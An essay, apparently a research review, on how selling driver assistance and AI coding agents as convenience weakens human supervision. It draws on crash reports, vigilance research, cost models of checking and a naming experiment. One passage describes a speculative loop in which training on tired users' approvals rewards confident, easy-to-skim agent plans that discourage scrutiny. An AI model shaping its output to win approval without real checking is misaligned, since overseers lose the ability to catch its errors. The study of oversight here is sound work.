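# How Selling Partial Automation as Convenience Affects Human Oversight of AI

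## What partial automation asks of the person in charge

Partial automation does most of a task while a person stays responsible for watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. The best-known example is driver assistance that steers a car and controls its speed. Other examples are software that reads medical images for a doctor to confirm and coding agents, which write and run code for a programmer who is responsible for the result. Companies often market these products as a way to save effort. Whether the products work well is a separate question from whether this marketing, or the pleasure of using them, makes people check less carefully.

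On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Ford's BlueCruise system was steering and holding the speed in a mode that allows hands-free driving. The car in front changed lanes just in time to avoid a Honda stopped in the lane, but the Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Avoiding the crash depended almost entirely on the driver noticing the stopped car and acting. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Ford also would not expect its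 emergency braking to recognize a stationary car with enough confidence in such conditions. The owner's manual does not specify the 65 mph limit.

A radiologist has more time. Software may have already marked something suspicious on the mammogram, or left it unmarked. Either way, the radiologist has to form an opinion of the image with the software's result in view, and then sign the report.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can show a permission prompt asking the user to approve a command or file change before it happens. A programmer may take a second or two to read the line of text and click. These prompts were the default when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which says they lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most of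 its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An automated check now vets each action in that mode, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The driver, the radiologist and the programmer have all moved from doing a job to supervising one, which makes different demands on them. A driver has to watch the road to steer, but someone who supervises can look away for a long time before anything happens. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cites a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the airspace than when they controlled it, and the gap grew in heavy traffic.

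### Levels of automation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), by how the work is divided between car and driver. Levels 1 to 3 matter most here. At Level 1, the car controls either its speed or its position in the lane. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead. At Level 2, the car controls both, and the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals.

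The car does more at Level 2 than at Level 1, but the driver must still watch the road; the car takes over that job at Level 3. The consumer chart in SAE Update (2022) states that a Level 2 driver is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states the rule more plainly: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

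A car can therefore become very capable without leaving Level 2. Mercedes-Benz is about to offer American drivers a Level 2 system that travels through city streets from a starting point to a destination, but the driver must directly supervise it, as DeMattia notes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Audi is putting hands-free Level 2 driving in its largest SUV years after it gave up on Level 3, according to Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026).

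The levels describe the role a designer expects the driver to perform, even if the driver doesn't perform it. In SAE International's own example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. A Level 2 label therefore identifies who is responsible, but not whether that person is paying attention.

The SAE levels cover only road vehicles, but a rough equivalent for other work is easy to draw up:

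| | Driving | Reviewing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine helps with part of the task | Level 1: speed or steering | Software measures a growth; the doctor reads the scan | An editor suggests the next line |
| Machine does most of it, person checks throughout | Level 2: speed and steering | Software proposes a reading; the doctor confirms or corrects it | An agent writes and runs code; the programmer approves its actions |
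| Machine works alone within limits, then calls for help | Level 3: car drives until it requests a takeover | Software clears routine cases and refers the rest | An agent works unattended and stops when it gets stuck |

The fit is loose because supervision differs between fields. A driver may have two seconds to respond, while a doctor can look at an image again. A programmer supervises when the agent asks to act and again when the finished code comes back. Some mistakes in that code will be silent defects, which the available automatic tests do not reveal. Claude Code's newer default falls between the bottom two rows. It returns to manual approvals after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the programmer remains answerable for the code throughout.

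### How supervision goes wrong

Vigilance is sustained readiness to notice rare events that need a response. A driver is vigilant if, after forty minutes without incident, they still notice brake lights ahead immediately. Vigilance is hard to maintain because the work is monotonous and the failures are rare and unpredictable.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. A driver is complacent, for example, if he answers a text message because the car has handled every bend so far. By this definition, someone who ignores a machine that almost never fails, in a job where failure does no harm, is not complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

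Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what the machine missed, instead of weighing the other evidence. It concerns how people use the machine's answer more than how closely they monitor the machine. The standard worry is that a radiologist will miss a faint tumor because the software didn't mark it.

Overreliance is depending on a system in cases it does not handle correctly. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The review also covers the opposite mistake, which gets less attention. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

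Calibrated trust lies between those errors and matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A programmer with calibrated trust might let an agent rename variables without reading the changes, but study any command that deletes a database. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between degrees of capability. A driver could judge BlueCruise fairly on average and still trust it equally when following moving traffic and when approaching a parked car. That driver's trust has poor resolution and is too high when a parked car appears.

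### What products promise

Framing is what a product's name, advertising, training material and default settings convey to users about what the product does and what they must do. It can carry three messages: the system is capable, it saves effort, and the user remains responsible. Mercedes conveys all three. According to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, the company's new system will drive almost the whole route and make driving less stressful, but the driver has to keep an eye on things. Ford reminds drivers of their duty in the owner's manual: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

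Selling partial automation as convenience emphasizes saved effort more than the duty to supervise. Coding tools are clear examples because the effort they save is often the effort of checking. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the complaint about frequent approval requests is that nobody can "kick off a large task and walk away." Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who does not want to "sit there and click approve all the time."

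An exaggerated claim of capability gives people a false belief about what the machine can handle. A promise of ease could do harm even when people understand what the machine can handle, because it might suggest that they aren't expected to watch it constantly. Researchers have tended to study the two messages together. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) compared a brand that stressed capability and a lighter workload with one that stressed limits and the driver's responsibility, so its results cannot show which message caused a difference between the groups.

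Safety researchers and advertisers mean different things by "convenience," and the two meanings are easy to confuse. The industry usually pairs the word with safety, as when SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) links automated features to consumers' "increased safety and convenience." Safety researchers use it to distinguish convenience from safety. In a 2024 statement, David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" after crash records gave little evidence that it prevents collisions. Harkey was denying a safety benefit. Neither his remark nor Homendy's similar description of these systems is evidence that drivers who hear the word "convenience" grow careless.

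Homendy, the NTSB chair, drives a Level 2 car and often uses its adaptive cruise control, but she leaves the lane-centering off because, she says, "I will get distracted." Few people can know the limits of these systems better. If even she expects to pay less attention with lane-centering on, correcting drivers' beliefs about these systems may not be enough to keep them attentive.

### From framing to missed errors

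The claim to be tested is that framing changes what people believe about a system, that those beliefs change how closely they monitor it, and that how closely they monitor it changes how many of its errors they catch. Lee and See describe the step from beliefs to monitoring more fully, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. People can trust a system but not rely on it because they lack time or because switching it on is too much trouble.

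Each link needs its own evidence. To test the link from framing to belief, researchers can randomly assign people to receive different descriptions of the same system, then ask what they think it does. The system has to stay the same because people also learn from how it performs. SAE International slides from 2018 describe a similar experiment that varied drivers' expectations independently of what the car could do. The slides also list news reports, articles and blogs among the sources of expectations, so a company's own words are only part of what shapes a buyer's expectations.

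Testing whether beliefs affect monitoring requires a record of behavior, because people who say they would stay alert may not. Testing whether less monitoring leads to more missed errors requires counting the errors missed, because drivers may look away only on empty stretches of road. A German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, summarized by Singer and Jenness, followed the chain from introductory text to crashes, but it used a Level 3 car and text that promoted trust rather than ease.

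People who enjoy being free of the work may also watch the machine less, even if they believe nothing false about it. To show this, researchers would have to measure enjoyment and belief separately and find that enjoyment predicts missed errors among people with the same beliefs. The two are hard to separate because people may enjoy a system that has worked well for them, and that experience could also shape their beliefs about it.

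Several other causes produce the same symptoms. One is reliability, since people who have seen a machine succeed many times watch it less, however it was advertised, and some of that relaxation is reasonable. Another is habit. In an Anthropic test of approval prompts, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The product's description is unlikely to explain a decline within a single session.

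Competing tasks draw a supervisor's attention away from the machine, and Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that having too little to do shrinks the capacity for attention itself. Some supervisors are also unfit to supervise. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Ford in BlueCruise mode killed two people in Philadelphia. The NTSB found that its driver was impaired by alcohol, had probably been using a phone, and was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The agency also cited overreliance on the automation, but no one could isolate the effect of Ford's marketing from so many other factors.

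### Measuring oversight

Most measures of supervision record behavior that usually accompanies checking. BlueCruise uses two such measures. When it requires hands on the wheel, a sensor measures turning force on it, and the driver gets a first warning after 15 seconds without any. In hands-free mode, a camera tracks the driver's gaze, and the driver gets an alert after looking away from the road for 5 seconds. Researchers use similar signals, which are good for detecting gross neglect, such as a driver watching a film.

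A driver who is watching the road may still not be ready to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers and highly reliable automation. After half an hour, the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drove into the object while looking at it. They saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

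Approval rates have a different weakness, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign of reflexive clicking. That may be right, but the company also says that most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those too. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Even so, people may reject a plan because they want something else, so rejections are weak evidence of how well they would spot a dangerous command. Time spent on a decision is just as hard to interpret, since an expert may be quick and a confused novice slow.

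Researchers can measure how often people catch errors by planting one on purpose, because they then know the right answer in advance. Anthropic had a research vendor replace one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. This is the only measure here that directly counts how often people stop a dangerous action, which an approval rate can't show.

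The result still needs careful interpretation because the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic published it to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The study also compared people with software, so it provides no evidence about framing. A catch rate alone can make a supervisor look better than they are, since someone who refused every command would have caught every planted error but been useless to work with. A good test also counts how often people reject work that was fine.

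## Theories of why people stop checking

The people in Anthropic's test of approval prompts blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They may have grown tired, been thinking about the rest of their work, come to believe the agent was safe, or decided that reading every prompt wasn't worth the trouble. Researchers have developed each of these explanations into a theory. The theories differ on how much a product's description could matter and what would get people checking again.

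### Watching for rare events

Radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals the longer they sat at their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this decline, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. It usually appears after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous work and can appear within five. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from Mackworth's studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to monitor for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm breaks.

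Psychologists disagree about the cause. The older view is that dull tasks under-stimulate people, so their attention drifts. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that watching is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention. In the research they review, people report a high workload and finish less engaged and more distressed, and ultrasound readings of the brain change as performance falls. Helton and Russell (2015) call these the "under-load" and "over-load" theories, and mention researchers who are looking for a compromise. A second task might make supervisors more alert if they are bored, but if they are worn out, it will make things worse and they need a rest instead.

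On either version, attention fades whatever the product is called. Marketing could still do some harm by encouraging people to supervise for longer, for example if a driver skips a stop because they expect to arrive rested. And if Warm and colleagues are right that continuous watching is tiring, an advertisement that promises relief from effort misdescribes the supervisor's job.

### Attention goes to other tasks

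Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

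After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the vigilance theory, since people did best when their only task was to watch. Lee and See report that later experiments with experienced pilots, and with infrequent faults, gave the same pattern, which addresses the objection that the original participants were novices and the faults unrealistically common. These results suggest that people move their attention from a machine that behaves consistently to tasks that require action.

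The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* identifies attention as the common element in complacency and automation bias. It finds both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. If so, a warning in an owner's manual will probably have little effect, and a more cautious brand name might not have much either. Selling a car as convenient could still matter if it encourages drivers to take up a task that competes with monitoring for their attention, such as catching up on messages.

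General attitudes are a poor guide to how well someone will monitor a system. In another 1993 study, which Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of the failures of a system whose reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The researchers had not expected this result, which is a reason to be careful with studies that measure trust by questionnaire and infer monitoring from it.

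### A wrong picture of the machine

Lee and See put more weight on what people believe. They argue that trust depends on information about how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A new owner has seen little of its performance and may know nothing about how it works, so reputation, gossip and the maker's framing of its purpose can influence the owner's trust.

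A system's appearance can also raise trust without showing what it can do. In research that Lee and See review, pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A single brand name poses a related problem, because it covers a whole product while the failures may be concentrated in one function. Lee and See call trust "functionally specific" when it matches the machine's ability at each function.

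Wrong beliefs can sustain themselves. People who trust a machine monitor it less, so they notice fewer of its failures, and their trust grows.

This theory suggests that better information should help, and sometimes it does. Pilots who knew that a display predicting the paths of other aircraft was not completely reliable divided their attention appropriately between the predictions and the raw data. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, presumably because they can work around it. These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that instructions fail to prevent automation bias. They may both be true if people benefit from knowing where a machine fails but not from a general reminder to be careful.

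### Saving effort

People who check less may often be acting sensibly. Lee and See mention a proposal by the psychologist Neville Moray that operators may monitor close to optimally, balancing the effort of looking against the probability of a failure. A person who monitors this way will still miss some faults, and those misses alone don't show carelessness.

A made-up example shows how the calculation works. A check pays if:

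fault rate × loss from a fault × chance of catching the fault > cost of the check

Suppose an agent makes 1 serious fault in 200 tasks, each fault costs $2,000, and a check catches 60% of faults. The expected benefit of a check is then $6.00. A check takes three minutes of a person's time at $90 an hour, so it costs $4.50 and is worth doing. Small changes can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Benefit of a check | Cost of a check | Check? |
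|---|---|---|---|
| User knows the true rate, 1 in 200 | $6.00 | $4.50 | Yes |
| Framing makes the user believe 1 in 500 | $2.40 | $4.50 | No |
| User knows the true rate, but interrupting pleasant work feels like losing a further $2 | $6.00 | $6.50 | No |
| User knows the true rate, but the employer bears half the loss | $3.00 | $4.50 | No |

In the second row, the user has made a mistake that the true fault rate would correct. The user in the third row has no false beliefs but finds it unpleasant to stop and check, so hearing the fault rate again would change nothing. Convenience framing could therefore reduce checking without deceiving anyone, if it leads people to expect uninterrupted work and so makes each interruption more annoying.

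Checking is worthwhile only if the fault rate is above the break-even rate of about 1 in 267. Someone who believes the rate is 1 in 260 will therefore check every time, while someone who believes it is 1 in 270 never will. Real people are surely less mechanical, but near the break-even rate, a slight change in belief or annoyance could have a large effect on their behavior.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a fuller version of this choice. Their worker decides whether to do a task or hand it to an AI system, and how much effort, *s*, to put into checking the result. The net gain from checking is:

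(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*𝓌 − *C*𝓌] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*ᵥ(*s*)

Here *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI is right, and *p*𝓌 is the chance that the worker gets it right when redoing the task. The worker gains *b* from success and loses *ℓ* from failure. *C*𝓌 is the burden of redoing the work, *Cᵥ*(*s*) is the burden of checking, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance of detecting an error. If the first bit of checking adds more burden than benefit, the best choice is not to check at all. In the basic model the worker delegates everything or nothing, so a tiny difference in ability can determine whether a worker does the whole job by hand or hands it over unchecked.

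If errors harm the employer more than the worker, as in the last row of the table, that is enough to leave the employer worse off in this model, even when no one is biased or misinformed. Overestimating the AI's reliability makes the damage worse. A more capable AI can also lower the quality of results from people who are bad at checking, because they become more willing to delegate.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched expert labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the AI. When the clinician could see the AI's output, they matched the labels in 39.5% of cases and spent about a third less time. The clinician seems to have traded accuracy for speed, but one person's readings of 38 cases can't establish that.

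*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides experimental evidence that people respond to the effort of checking. In its five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for accuracy. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes, where following an explanation was much less work than solving the maze, but made no difference in easy ones. Explanations that were easier to check helped more.

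The theory can explain too much. Vasconcelos and colleagues allow that people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously. If the costs also include effort and annoyance, researchers can explain almost any lapse after the fact as a reasonable trade-off. They can only really test the theory when they set the costs themselves, as they did with the mazes.

Users give mixed accounts of whether they choose to skip checks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked more when a task was important and less when they were rushed. Repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another called skipping checks "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But a third participant said of busy periods, "I might not even realize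 that I am doing it mindlessly," which is hard to describe as a calculation about whether checking is worthwhile.

### What a clean record teaches

People who do weigh whether checking is worth the effort still need to estimate the fault rate, and personal experience is a poor way to do it. With 1 fault in 200 tasks, the chance of seeing none in 50 tasks is (199/200)⁵⁰, or about 78%. With 1 fault in 500, it is about 90%. A user who sees no faults in 50 tasks therefore learns very little about which kind of system they have. At the higher fault rate, they would need about 600 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault.

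The other 22% of users are misled into overestimating the fault rate. A person who sees one fault in 50 uses might reasonably guess a rate of 2%, four times the true rate.

These figures also hold only if every fault is visible. If a check catches only 60% of faults, about 86% of users will notice nothing wrong in 50 uses even if they check each time. Users who don't check at all may never learn about the silent faults. So a company's description might matter for longer than expected, because ordinary use is slow to correct it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when an agent should stop for confirmation, warns that optimistic messages based on benchmark scores can lead users to trust an agent too much and even stop verifying its work. Its model does not measure whether this happens.

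### Losing the skill to intervene

Bainbridge worried mainly that automation removes the practice people need to take over. In process plants, experienced operators bring the output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. An expert who spends months monitoring loses the fine timing and may become a beginner again. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Operators need a current picture of the plant as well. Some who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

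The problem looks smaller than it is during the first years of automation, because the people watching the machines used to do the work themselves. Their successors will not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

People also do not always welcome being relieved of work. Bainbridge described monitoring as a "very boring but very responsible" job, and she knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present.

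*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers. In the paper's illustration, the organization detects 99.3% of errors while the best checker is working, compared with 86.8% for the weakest one. But with the best checker, the organization stops paying for routine practice. When that checker first fails, the reviewers catch 21.5% of errors, whereas reviewers who had worked with a less informative checker catch 75.0%. Managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice is expensive, so a shortage of skill need not come from complacency.

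Evidence for the decline is suggestive. Gan and Gan cite an observational study in which the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths during colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance was introduced. Different patients or less effort could account for some of the drop. US nuclear regulators already take the risk seriously, requiring licensed reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active.

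Whether checking is worth its cost also depends on skill. If lost practice or fatigue cuts the catch rate in the worked example from 60% to 40%, a check is worth $4.00 but still costs $4.50, so a person who has become bad at checking has a fair reason to stop.

### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it, summarizing their position as "oversight degrades the overseer." Users develop approval fatigue because they want the task finished but also have to check each step, while plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can read them. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's judgment sharp.

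They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can use people's approvals to train later versions of a system. If tired people approve plans because they read well, training rewards plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, which give the next supervisor even less reason to stop and think.

Decades of automation research support the first half of the argument, but the loop is more speculative. The evidence for mental decline with AI use includes developers' self-reports and a brain-recording study of people writing essays, and neither measures how many errors a supervisor of agents would miss.

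One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission partway through a plan that the user must keep track of. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

A better objection, I think many readers will feel, is that less checking can be correct when a system improves.

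If the fault rate in the worked example fell to 1 in 1,000, each check would cost $4.50 and save $1.20 on average, so a person who kept checking everything would be wasting money. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-aligned systems will not make oversight obsolete, because failures are bound to occur when agents act in human settings. Their argument still allows that people should check less as faults become rarer, and they recommend saving human attention for decisions that need it.

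The milder claim has limits. People tend to give bigger jobs to better assistants, and if the loss from a fault rose to $10,000, a check at the new rate would again be worth $6.00. Checking also has benefits the calculation leaves out, such as keeping skills in use. *When Should Users Check?* adds that as errors become rare, the value of checking comes less from catching them and more from keeping the user's trust accurate.

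### Remedies and where they conflict

If people stop checking because they have wrong beliefs about the system, the remedy is to give them accurate information. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and to show how a system has performed in different situations. Accurate information can also reduce checking. On the figures above, a user who believes the fault rate is 1 in 200 would be right to stop checking after learning that it is 1 in 500.

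If the vigilance theory is right, breaks and rotation should help, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. A break should help a tired driver, but it won't do much for a rested one who is sure the car can detect a stopped vehicle.

If people's attention has moved to other tasks, designers can force them to engage. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, 10 minutes of manual control during a monitoring task substantially improved people's later detection of automation failures. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, mainly to preserve skill. The effort-saving theory implies that forced engagement may not work, because each required step takes effort and people may find the easiest way to satisfy it, such as nudging the steering wheel without looking up. If watching is already exhausting, extra demands could also make attention decline faster.

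Experts also disagree about planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose hiding known mistakes in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling people afterward which errors were planted might reduce that risk.

If the effort-saving theory is right, one remedy is to make checks cheaper. If the check in the example took one minute instead of three, with the same catch rate, it would cost $1.50. It would then be worth doing for the user who believes the error rate is 1 in 500, and for the user who feels a $2 loss at every interruption. It would still not seem worthwhile to someone with both problems, for whom it would cost $3.50 and seem to be worth $2.40.

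The theories also differ on the expected effect of changing only a product's description. If people stop checking because of wrong beliefs about the system, a modest description should lower their estimate of it and make them check more. If effort and enjoyment are the cause, two groups given different descriptions could hold the same beliefs and still check at different rates. If fatigue or competing tasks matter most, the description should matter much less than the length of the session and the amount of other work.

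## Experiments that change a system's name or description

Researchers have studied the effect of a product's description mostly with cars. The simplest method is to give drivers only a system's name and ask what they would expect from it.

### What drivers infer from a name

In 2018 the motorists' association AAA found that 40% of 1,003 US drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot and ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. It isn't possible to tell from that figure alone whether the names caused the confusion, because drivers who had read about driverless cars might have expected the same of a system with a less ambitious name, such as Lane Helper.

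*Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* (Nees, 2018) asked an online sample of drivers who is responsible for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring under each of 13 terms. They rated each task separately, from 1 (entirely the human) to 7 (entirely the vehicle). In several cases the ratings did not match the technical definition of the term or what the cars could do. The monitoring ratings matter most for oversight. A Level 2 car does steer, but its driver must do the monitoring, and a driver who believes the car does it may stop watching the road.

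A modest name can also confuse people. In *What's in a Name*, an online survey by Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues (2017), drivers expected less automation from systems with "Cruise" in their names. "Assist" seemed to leave them unsure whether the system was assisting them or they were assisting it.

*What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) is the best of these surveys. It polled a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. Each person heard two of five real Level 2 system names, chosen at random, so about 800 people judged each name. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with no more than 33% for any other name, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Autopilot also had the highest percentage for reading, texting and every other behavior in the survey. Six percent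 thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Responses to the other four names differed much less from one another, even though the names ranged from Traffic Jam Assist to Super Cruise. So the survey is better evidence about one unusual name than about bold names in general. The interviewers did not mention Tesla, but many drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot already, and random assignment cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of its reputation.

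Respondents made the opposite error about Super Cruise. It was the only one of the five systems that did not require hands on the wheel, because it used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Yet at most a third of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. Some may have known this was allowed and still thought it unwise, but few respondents had driven a car with any Level 2 system, so most were probably guessing from the name.

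These surveys support the link from framing to belief, but they say little about monitoring.

### One car sold in two ways

Singer and Jenness ran their study on a real road and invented two names for the same driving system, so that a real product's reputation would not affect the results. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and gave them all the same car, a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise and its logos covered. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" and half about "DriveAssist". In each half, 15 people read a booklet, 15 watched a video, and 15 sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on a freeway.

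The researchers adapted both versions from Cadillac's guide and brochure. The AutonoDrive materials described the system as "a powerful self-driving feature" that "takes the stress out of driving" and showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. The DriveAssist materials warned that the system "does not work reliably in all conditions" and showed the driver with her hands in her lap, near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice.

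After this training, 88 of the 90 people correctly answered that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. They disagreed about what the car would do if they didn't. The table shows some of the results. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the description had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

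| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the drive** | | | |
| Expected the car to avoid a vehicle moving over from the next lane | 4% | 42% | <0.001 |
| Expected the car to slow down for a tight curve | 27% | 56% | 0.022 |
| More willing to eat than in an ordinary car | 27% | 65% | 0.001 |
| More willing to make a handheld phone call | 13% | 45% | 0.014 |
| More willing to text | 13% | 29% | 0.23 |
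| **During the drive** | | | |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% | 0.014 |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% | 0.013 |

The AutonoDrive group, which saw the upbeat materials, was significantly more confident in the car than the DriveAssist group on all eight questions about avoiding a collision. On the 18 questions about ordinary control of the car, it was significantly more confident on only seven. On five of the other eleven, including those about heavy rain and heavy snow, a slightly larger share of the DriveAssist group expected the car to cope.

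The driving results are harder to interpret. Both groups drove about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland highway, which took around 35 minutes, and used the system for more than 90% of the route. In a stretch soon after they first switched the system on, the AutonoDrive group had their hands off the wheel 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the DriveAssist group. But Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so drivers who took their hands off the wheel were using it as intended. Singer and Jenness treated the position of drivers' hands and feet as a sign of confidence. They did not report where drivers looked, which would have been a better measure of monitoring.

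### The unexpected handover

Near the end of the eastbound leg, the system gave control back without advance notice. A light bar on the steering wheel flashed red and the car beeped. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to grasp the wheel, and the slowest took 12. The researchers had set a limit of four seconds beforehand. Of the drivers whose times they could classify, 58 responded within that limit and 15 took longer.

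The description did not significantly affect whether people met that limit (*p* = 0.22). A Singer and Jenness fact sheet nevertheless lists slower responses among the key findings, because 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. Those percentages represent only about ten people in total, and the researchers had chosen a different limit for their test.

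The results also don't rule out the possibility that the description affected response times. If the AutonoDrive materials tripled the share of slow drivers, from 10% to 30%, an experiment with about 37 drivers in each group would detect the difference only about 60% of the time.

The kind of training did make a significant difference (*p* = 0.043). People who had seen the in-person demonstration, in which the car drove itself for several miles with a researcher at the wheel, were the least likely to respond within four seconds. They also kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the booklet group and 49% for the video group. I find this the most uncomfortable result in the study, because the demonstration group rated their training as more useful for learning to switch the system on than the video group did.

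The handover was an imperfect test for everyone. A researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest takeover times. Some drivers may have waited to be told. Others had already experienced an unplanned handover earlier in the drive, possibly because of sun glare.

### Whether only the emphasis changed

Singer and Jenness say that neither version contained false information or left out anything important for safety. If they are right, the experiment shows that true statements can mislead when the emphasis is wrong, but I doubt their claim is entirely accurate.

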